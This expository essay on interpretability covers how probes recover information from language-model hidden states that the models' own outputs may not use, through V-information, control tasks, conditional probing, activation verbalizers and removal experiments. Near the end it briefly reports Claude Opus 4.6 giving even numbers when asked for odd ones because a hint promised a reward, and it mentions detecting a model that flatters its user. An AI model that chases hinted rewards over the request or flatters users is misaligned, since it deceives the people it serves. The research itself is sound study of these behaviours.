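# Information that probes can decode and information that a language model can use

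## Probes, model outputs and usable information

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature of a text from a neural network's internal activity as the network processes that text. The feature might be a word's part of speech, the topic of a question or the truth of a statement. Researchers use probes to study what information a language model has extracted from its input, and they have repeatedly found that a probe can recover the right answer from inside a model that outputs the wrong one.

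Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a large gap of this kind. They asked eight language models yes-or-no questions about fictional worlds whose rules contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Each prompt contained enough evidence to determine the correct answer. A simple probe recovered that answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model, but the models' own answers were correct between 35% and 52.5% of the time, which is about chance or worse.

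Whether those models had the answer depends on what extracts it and how. The researcher's classifier and the model's own final step both draw on the same internal activity, but they differ in what they can extract from it.

### From text to next-token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which the model's layers revise one after another. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about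 13 million numbers.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The second, a small network, transforms the information at each token separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden state rather than replacing it. If h is the hidden state that enters a layer and Δ is what the layer computes, then h + Δ goes on to the next layer. This design tends to preserve old information, including information that no later step needs.

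Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the last token of the prompt is the only position with access to the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that position, and researchers often place their probes there too.

At the top of the stack sits the output readout, also called the unembedding or LM head. For every token t in its vocabulary the model stores a fixed list of weights, w_t, as long as a hidden state. The score for t is the sum of the products of the two lists, number by number:

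score(t) = w_t · h

A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. For a yes-or-no question the interesting quantity is the margin between two scores:

margin = score(YES) − score(NO) = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

If we ignore a rescaling step just before the readout, the model's choice depends only on which side of one fixed boundary the last hidden state falls on. The logit lens applies the same readout to the hidden state of a middle layer, to show which tokens the model would favour if processing stopped there.

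### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts whose labels are known, runs them through the model and saves the hidden states from a chosen layer. The model's own weights stay as they are. The usual probe is linear:

P(Y = 1) = σ(w · h + b)

Here Y is the feature, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are the probe's own weights. Training adjusts w and b to fit the predicted probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used in training. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. It fits a separate probe at each layer for features such as the number of brackets still open at some point in a sequence, or the arithmetic operation performed in a solution step. If such a probe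 does well on the test data, the feature is decodable at that layer by that kind of probe.

Splitting data into training and test sets needs more care than it usually gets. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes probes that scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The data were 1,500 statements about cities together with their negations, divided at random. The likely reason for the low scores was that a statement could land in the training set while its negation landed in the test set. A probe that learned to associate "India" with truth in the training set would then be wrong on the test set, where the association was reversed. Ding and Zhang avoided this problem by keeping each question and its reversed version in the same set.

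Even a clean test doesn't show what information a probe relies on. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trains probes to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicts this better than chance, so a probe could be relying on length unless the test controls for it. To address this kind of problem, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. Decodability is weak if the probe works on new data of the same kind, and strong if the same probe, without retraining, still works after a deliberate change to the inputs that changes the feature. Control tasks with random labels and comparisons against simpler inputs also help rule out other explanations for a probe's accuracy.

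Accuracy and AUC are two ways to score a probe. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A probe with a high AUC can still give many wrong answers if its cut-off is badly placed. For example, if a probe scores two true statements 0.4 and 0.3 and two false ones 0.2 and 0.1, its AUC is 1.0 because both true statements score higher than both false ones. But a cut-off of 0.5 would label all four false, so accuracy would be 50%.

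### Changing hidden states and changing weights

Probing observes a model and leaves it alone. To learn whether a hidden state matters, one has to alter it and see what happens.

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs by replacing h with h + αv, where v is a vector associated with a concept and α sets the strength of the change. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares steering with ordinary prompting. The two methods are similar in that extra words in a prompt also change the hidden states that later tokens attend to.

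Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, layer or position. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, runs the second for comparison, then repeats the second run with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the answer changes to "Paris", that one state was enough to carry the difference between the two answers. If the answer stays the same, the difference may lie elsewhere.

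Both interventions last for a single run. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes how the model behaves from then on. Researchers often keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights called an adapter, most commonly a LoRA adapter.

### Four separate claims

Saying that a model "has" a piece of information can mean any of four things. The information may be decodable, so that a probe can recover it. It may affect behaviour, so that changing it changes what the model does. The model may be able to use it to correctly answer questions that call for it. Or the model may be able to report it, which means giving a correct description of its own internal state that is caused by that state. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

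Researchers have examined the step from decodable to influential information most. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes among its principles that decodable information differs from information that later computation uses. It cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that the training task did not require. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) also measures how much of the variation in hidden states the decoded information explains. In the top layers of a network tuned to identify speakers, a probe can identify speech sounds with non-trivial accuracy, yet those sounds account for a negligible share of the variation. Probes trained on labels recover information just as readily when it explains little of the variation as when it explains much of it.

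A model can also use information that probes can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the early layers, the image patches that contain objects drive the final count, although probes can barely decode the count there. In the last layers, probes decode it easily from both object and background patches, but attention no longer seems to carry it to the token that produces the answer, so selecting layers by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong ones.

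Philosophers have made use part of the definition of representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out criteria for claiming that a model represents a feature, including that the model uses the information for the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes such claims less general and so less useful as explanations. Neither position settles the empirical question of whether the later computation depends on the feature.

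Interventions only partly show whether a model uses information that a probe can decode. Hu and colleagues describe a result from zebra finches in which briefly silencing a certain brain region stops the bird's song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region eventually sing again. The sudden silencing has this effect because it also disrupts downstream circuits. Similarly, when researchers knock out an attention component in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. A state may therefore be relevant even if patching it changes nothing, and a large change does not show what the state was for.

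Ding and Zhang's experiments show that a feature can affect a model's output without yielding right answers. At layer 27 of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, they removed the direction their method had identified. This eliminated 96.3% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for a question and for its reversed counterpart, whereas removing a random direction left the difference practically unchanged. The direction therefore took part in the computation. But pushing hidden states along it hardly changed the yes-or-no answers. Copying over the whole hidden state from a matched commonsense question worked better and corrected 57.1% of 42 wrong answers. The removal test used 30 pairs of commonsense questions, while the puzzling errors occurred on questions that defy common sense, so the test doesn't show whether the direction contributed to those errors.

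*Structured but Silent* (2026) also compares probes directly with a model's answers, but for a different feature: the capabilities needed to handle a query. Llama 3.1 8B had to label each query on three scales at once. Probes got all three labels right for 94.02% of queries, and the model's answers did for 68.04%. Only the probes were fully right on 29.6% of queries, compared with 3.6% where only the model was. The comparison was not quite even, because the probes were trained on the labelling scheme, whereas the model had four examples in its prompt.

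Showing that a model can report a state requires further evidence, because something other than the state can cause a true statement about it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tests for this by injecting a state associated with pain into models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and asking what they register. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the models never named pain. In the remaining combination, a Llama model named it in 4 of 120 trials, but a control report produced from the text alone, without the injected state, named it in 3 of the same 120. The 4 reports are therefore little evidence that the injected state prompted the words.

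*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) finds a similarly loose link between reports and behaviour for tip-of-the-tongue states. Across fourteen models, the number of outputs reporting this state ranged from 4 to 1,468 per model, while a count based on behaviour ranged from 132 to 521. Most of the variation in the reports evidently reflects the output style of each model family.

### Information for a limited reader

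Claims about decodability need a measure of information, and the standard one fits badly. In Claude Shannon's theory, the entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about Y in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a foregone conclusion. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Shannon's formula does not account for how hard it is to work out Y from X. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of intercepted enemy messages in code. A reader with unlimited computing power could break the code, so by Shannon's measure the messages hold a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, even though they hold almost no usable information for anyone else.

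Xu and colleagues address this by specifying a predictive family V, the set of functions that may be used to predict Y from X. Each function takes X and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. V might contain all logistic regressions, or all neural networks of a certain size. It must meet one condition, called optional ignorance, which ensures that X can always be ignored. For any forecast that a member of V can produce, V must also contain a member that gives the same forecast for every value of X.

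Forecasts earn a log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened loses −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits, and confidence in the wrong outcome is expensive: a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve, or more strictly the limit that they can approach:

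H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y|nothing) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The V-information from X to Y is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|nothing) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, V-entropy becomes Shannon entropy and V-information becomes mutual information. For certain families of linear predictors, V-information is a multiple of the share of variance explained in ordinary regression. It is never negative, because of optional ignorance, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. It can also change when X and Y are swapped. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but factoring the product is believed to be hard, so for a reader with limited computing power, the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

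V-information can violate the data processing inequality, Shannon's rule that no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. The rule holds for a reader with unlimited computing power, who could have done the same computation unaided, but a limited reader can gain from having it done for them. Decrypting the messages leaves their mutual information with the enemy's plans unchanged, but raises their V-information for a reader of plain English from near zero to a substantial amount. Computation creates usable information in the sense that it makes information already present accessible to V.

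V-information settles a dispute over what probes should measure. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier proposal to treat probing as an estimate of mutual information. A hidden state is computed from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality it cannot hold more mutual information about, say, grammar than the raw sentence does. Some researchers concluded that probing means little. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that mutual information was the wrong target, because by that measure a unique, arbitrary serial number for each sentence would be as informative as the best language model's hidden states. V-information distinguishes the two. A probe's log loss on held-out data estimates V-entropy, and the choice of probe determines V. Hewitt and colleagues see that choice as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the feature.

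Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and that richer families need more data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a recent application of the idea, notes that the usual estimators assume the data for fitting and testing come from the same source. The theory does not cover how well a predictor will perform on new kinds of text.

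*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this principle. Its measure, like V-information, depends on the observer, but it quantifies how much structure a computationally limited observer can learn from a body of data, rather than how well the observer can predict one variable. One example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in board games from the rules alone. By classical accounts of information, it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training procedure are short.

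### A worked example with two bits

A case small enough to check by hand illustrates the theory. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Y = a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | ab | Y | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When a and b are unknown, Y has 1 bit of uncertainty, like a fair coin flip. Knowing both removes all of that uncertainty, so the pair (a, b) has 1 bit of mutual information with Y.

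Now let V be the set of logistic predictors. Each computes a score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability that Y = 1. The loss is log₂(1 + eˢ) when Y is 0 and log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when Y is 1. Because a and b contribute separate terms to the score, s(0,0) + s(1,1) always equals s(0,1) + s(1,0), so the exponents in the four losses add up to zero. The function log₂(1 + eᵗ) curves upwards, so its average over the four cases is at least its value at the average exponent, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A predictor that assigns a probability of 50% in every case achieves this minimum, so the V-information is 0 bits.

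A linear rule that answers 1 unless both flips are 0 predicts their XOR with 75% accuracy. It still provides zero bits of usable information, because log loss penalizes its confident mistake when both flips are 1. Participants in the LessWrong discussion had to account for this 75% baseline when they judged probes for XOR.

Now suppose an earlier computation supplies the product ab as a third number. Y equals a + b − 2ab, so a logistic predictor can use the score k(a + b − 2ab − ½), which is k/2 when Y is 1 and −k/2 when Y is 0. With k = 10 the loss is about 0.01 bits, and larger values of k bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information is unchanged, since a and b already determine ab, but the logistic predictor can now use it.

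Finally, let (a, b, ab) be the last hidden state of a model that should answer YES when Y is 1. Suppose its output readout gives no weight to ab, and its margin is k(a − ½). A probe on the hidden state can still extract 1 bit of information about Y. But the model answers YES whenever a is 1, which is right half the time, and its output carries no information about Y.

That last statement depends on which output one examines. If the readout had weighted a and b equally, the model's forecast would still have been worth 0 bits, but a person who saw the exact margin could have worked out Y, because a + b equals 1 exactly when Y is 1. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of output also matters in real models that answer questions about pictures. They asked whether a certain object was present and then probed for its properties. In Qwen3-VL-8B,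 a probe on the best hidden state always identified which of three shapes the object had. A probe on the two top scores, for "Yes" and "No", was right 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With the scores of the 30 to 40 highest-scoring tokens, accuracy rose to 87%.

The coordinate ab is also less contrived than it looks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that linear readouts for the XOR of two features are common in trained models. The LessWrong discussion concerns cases in LLaMA-2-13B where the XOR has no apparent use, such as combining whether a statement starts with a particular name with whether it contains "not". One participant suggests that interference is the cause. The network computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, and a probe can exploit the difference if it is systematic. Another attempt on a different model reached only 75%, no better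 than the linear rule above, so the effect may not be universal. *Compressed Computation* also shows, in a toy network, that the XOR readout needs much larger weights than the readout for a single feature. If that holds more widely, a probe with large enough weights can decode such features, but their signal is faint for other readouts.

A probe can also miss information that the model uses. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that linear probes succeed because transformers pass information through linear steps, including the output readout. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear readout with a nonlinear one. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%, so the model's readout was using information that the linear probe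 could barely decode.

### Three boxes

John Hewitt, first author of *Conditional probing*, uses a thought experiment in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* to make the same distinctions without the algebra. He imagines three boxes that receive logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a formula with many true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that make the formula true. No known method solves all puzzles of this type, called 3SAT, in reasonable time.

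If a puzzle has a solution, the gold box prints it as zeros and ones. The "unk" box also solves the puzzle, but prints the solution in the nonsense words "blep" and "fren". Its makers flipped a coin when they built it to decide which word stands for 1, and told nobody the result. The "id" box prints a serial number that is different for each puzzle.

The boxes do not differ in any useful way by Shannon's measure, because the puzzle determines its solution and a serial number unique to the puzzle determines the puzzle. Under V-information with a family of simple decoders, the gold and unk boxes both carry the solution, and the id box carries nothing. A person with a few solved examples can work out what "blep" means in a minute, but no number of examples will help with the serial numbers of new puzzles.

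Hewitt thinks that neural networks resemble the unk box. They have already done most of the computation and stored the result in a code that nobody agreed on in advance, which the probe decodes. He sums this up as "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". The network may never use this knowledge, but he sets that objection aside because people build other systems from networks, adapting them in ways that are hard to foresee. For that purpose, it is worth knowing what can be extracted from a network whether or not the network currently relies on it. He adds that a book contains knowledge in the same sense.

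That position is reasonable for someone who wants to build on a network, but not for someone who wants to know why the network itself answered wrongly, because it sets aside what that person needs to explain. Suppose a second machine acts on what the unk box prints, and reads "blep" as 0 when the coin made it 1. The machine gets every variable wrong, even though the box's output contains all the solutions.

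### A fitted probe and a fixed network

A probe and a model can be compared in terms of V-information, although this is an interpretation of the theory and not one of its theorems. A linear probe is drawn from a large family of functions, one for each choice of w and b, and training on labelled examples picks the one that best fits the feature. The rest of the network, from the probed layer to the answer, is a single function. Its family contains only that function and the constant forecasts needed to meet the theory's condition of optional ignorance. Training shaped that function to predict text and follow instructions in general, without using these labels to fit it to this feature. Hewitt and colleagues mention an earlier, partly similar proposal that defines the family through the network's own weights.

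This reading makes the gap that Ding and Zhang found less puzzling. The margin between YES and NO, like the output of a linear probe, is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The two differ in how the weights were chosen and for what purpose. When Ding and Zhang applied the logit lens at the depth where their probe worked well, it scored between 50% and 58.3%. At that depth, the answer was in a form that a fitted linear probe could use but the model's own readout could not.

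The mapping from a probed hidden state to an answer is fixed only while the prompt and the weights stay the same. A different prompt leaves the weights unchanged but changes the hidden states of the surrounding tokens. Attention mixes those states into the computation, so the same probed state can lead to a different answer. In the two-bit example, a better prompt might cause earlier layers to write Y into the coordinate that the readout uses. Prompting has limits, though. Ding and Zhang tried more structured answer formats and concluded that the problem lay with verbal answers in general, not just one form of yes or no. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so the function itself. In the two-bit example, it would have to give b a weight of k and ab a weight of −2k. The model would then answer every case correctly from the same hidden state.

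## Parts of speech: when the probe supplies the answer

Parts of speech were among the first features researchers looked for inside language models, and probes decoded them easily. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that use context from both sides of each word. The probe assigned each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, and was right 97.2% of the time on ELMo's first layer.

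The same kind of probe scored 96.3% on a network that kept ELMo's word vectors but had random, untrained layers above them. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so if a probe can identify the word from the hidden state, it can learn the word's usual tag from its own training data rather than from the language model.

### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang devised the control task to measure how well a probe can do by memorizing. For each distinct word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, giving common tags a higher chance. Every occurrence of the word then carried that tag. If "cat" was assigned the tag for prepositions, it was labeled a preposition in every sentence.

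They then trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict these labels, and tested it on other sentences. No rule of grammar links the words to the labels, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its label. For words absent from the training set it can only guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random labels

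| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes with a hidden layer are small neural networks, which can combine the numbers in a hidden state in ways that a weighted sum cannot. With 1,000 units, such a probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. It can memorize a label for almost any word, which the real-tag accuracies alone would not show. Its 97.3% is therefore compatible with hidden states that contain little beyond the word's identity, though low selectivity doesn't establish that the probe memorized the real tags.

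On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real structure and 93.0% on a random substitute. The usual remedy at the time was dropout, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer helped and barely reduced accuracy on the real structure, which suggests that the popular probes were far larger than they needed to be.

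Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first (97.2%), and barely more accurate than on the untrained network. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network has computed from context.

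The control task relies on the questionable assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It ranked worst on selectivity among the probes compared, although another test in the same paper pointed the opposite way. A hidden state that identifies the word already contains everything needed to predict the random label except the lookup table, so a high control score may be partly due to the hidden state. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe that predicts them, and a probe that succeeds only by memorizing takes many bits to describe.

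Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the random labels to whatever shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by decoding only the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

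### What a hidden state adds to the word

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that hidden states encode the target property. That seems too strong for parts of speech. Even the selective linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, which required identifying many words. It may also have predicted the real tags by identifying words.

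Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with this directly by giving the word to the probe for free. Let h be the hidden state and B a baseline, here the word's vector before any context has entered. The older practice was to train one probe on each and subtract:

Perf(h) − Perf(B)

Conditional probing instead compares a probe that receives both with a probe that receives only the baseline:

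Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the two lists of numbers are joined end to end, and 0 is a list of zeros that replaces the hidden state.

Suppose that in a text of 100 words, 90 have only one possible tag and 10 have two equally likely ones. A probe on the words alone gets 95 right on average. Suppose also that a hidden state contains the correct tag for the 10 ambiguous words and nothing about the rest. A probe on this state alone gets those 10 right and guesses at the other 90, so the older method gives the state a large negative score, as if it added nothing to the words. A probe with both inputs gets all 100 right, so conditional probing credits the hidden state with the 5 points it adds.

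If performance is measured as negative log loss, the result estimates the V-information that the hidden state provides about the tag beyond what the word provides. For coarse parts of speech in ELMo, the older subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent gap between the layers disappears. Hewitt and colleagues found a clearer effect in RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer from 2019. By the older method, part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the part already available from the input word fades, while the part that comes from context remains until much deeper layers. For sentiment and for names of people and places, the choice of method made no difference.

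The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* handles several correlated features at once by reversing the direction of prediction. It starts from features that people can interpret and uses a linear regression to reconstruct the hidden state. The measure is the share of the variation that the regression fails to explain:

unexplained variance = squared reconstruction error / total squared variation

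The experimenters fit the regression with all features, then removed one group and refit it. If the error rose, that group contained information that the remaining features lacked. They applied this method to BERT, another early transformer, with one group of features for syntax (parts of speech, grammatical relations and position in the sentence tree) and another for words (standard word vectors). Removing either group raised the error in every layer, and removing the words raised it more. The correlation between words and grammar therefore doesn't fully explain why syntax can be decoded from BERT.

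The size of syntax's contribution is less certain. A group's contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe it and how informative they are. Word vectors also represent word identity imperfectly, so some of the contribution attributed to syntax in the regression could come from information about words that the vectors left out.

### Features that the task does not need

Every measurement so far uses only hidden states and labels. Deleting all the layers above the probed one would not change the results, so they cannot show that the model uses the information.

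Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a feature useless for a task and tested whether a probe could still decode it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs, so tense could not help with the task. Others were trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then tested how well a probe could tell present from past in new sentences, where guessing gives 50%. With one type of network, the probe scored 82.93% after ordinary training and 82.79% after training on the past tense alone. Results for singular and plural subjects were similarly close.

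Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and trained on the full data, a probe on the same type of network scored 61.4% on tense instead of 82.48%. A probe on a finished network detects the results of all its training, and the task the researcher is studying may have contributed little.

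The experiment's method for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the data. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial strings. The task was to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, a or b. The experimenters inserted the letter c, which had no bearing on the answer, into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant details when they have room for them.

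### Descriptions in sentences

These networks are outdated, but the same problem has returned in a more persuasive form. Researchers now feed a target model's hidden states into a second language model, rather than training a classifier for one feature. The second model describes the states in sentences or answers questions about them. It has far more capacity than any probe with a hidden layer, and it has its own knowledge of the world.

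*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of this type. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into an ordinary language model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describing model to answer questions about hidden states. The test questions came from earlier work and covered six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country named in the target's input. As a control, the experimenters gave the input text and the question, but no hidden states, to an ordinary copy of the model.

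With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only control 64%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that the describing model extracted anything from the target beyond the input.

Li and colleagues also showed that the describing model could be recovering the input text, a process called text inversion, and answering from its own knowledge. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the target's hidden states, then gave the reconstructed text to ordinary Llama. Llama answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% of the questions about which sport an athlete plays, compared with 84% for LIT.

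To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers invented people with invented attributes and trained only the target on their biographies. Given hidden states from prompts about these people, both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. The researchers then trained only the describing model on the biographies, and LIT scored between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version, so lucky guesses account for some of the score. But even the guesses came from what the describing model had learned, since the target had never encountered these facts.

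The 0% is harder to interpret, because a model can have a fact in its weights without retrieving it when a prompt merely mentions the person. In that case, the hidden states contain no such fact to describe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Activation Oracles* after running their own version of the test. Their fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

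Their describing models, called activation oracles, had much more varied training than LIT. They were right about 14% of the time with open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained open models. The oracles were trained only on hidden states from the original models, before those models learned about the invented people, and the attributes had no systematic link to the names. Some of the correct answers must therefore have come from the hidden states.

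Later researchers tried to build the control into the training. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, had a language model split a chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Training on these questions improved the oracle more than any other single change, but the oracle still often invented details. They also found that an oracle can fail in the same way as the models it describes. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, an earlier oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, even though the margin between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies a related failure, in which a fine-tuned oracle does not name a concept that is present in the hidden state. A describing model's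 failure to mention information is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use reconstruction instead of questions. One model describes a hidden state in words, and another rebuilds the hidden state from the description alone. This resembles the encoding probe, with a few paragraphs of text in place of a list of features. The rebuilt states capture 60% to 80% of the variation, but the descriptions contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which further training does not reduce. The researchers also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their accuracy tests.

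Their stronger evidence comes from changing the descriptions and running the model again. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description of its hidden state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into hidden states and steered the model with the difference between them. In about half of the attempts, the model dropped its rhyme on "rabbit", usually in favour of "mouse" or "house". The edit could have just made the word "mouse" more likely, so they ran another experiment that avoided this problem. They asked the model for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and steering with the difference, made odd answers much more common.

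## Board positions and medical answers: testing use by editing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned a reward into a penalty inside Claude Opus 4.6. They relied on the inference that if a model uses a feature, changing that feature in its hidden states should change its behaviour in a predictable way. But an edit can fail to produce the predicted change even when the model uses the feature, and can produce it even when the model doesn't.

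### Removing grammar from BERT

The bluntest edit is removal. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical features from BERT's hidden states and measured how well the model could still predict words. They began by training a linear probe for the feature. If the probe's weights are w, one can blind it by subtracting from each hidden state h the part that lies along w:

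h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Now w · h′ is 0 for every word, so this probe can no longer tell words apart. Another probe might still find the feature along a different direction, so they trained a new probe on the edited states, removed the direction it found, and repeated this until a new probe did almost no better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing so many directions might hurt a model regardless of what they contain, so the experiment included a control that removed the same number of random directions. This control serves roughly the same purpose for edits as selectivity does for probes. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because its input included the word itself.

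| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct without the feature | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
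| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about coarse parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which suggests that BERT's readout depends on that information. Removing information about where phrases start did no harm, even though a probe can detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage (p = 0.87).

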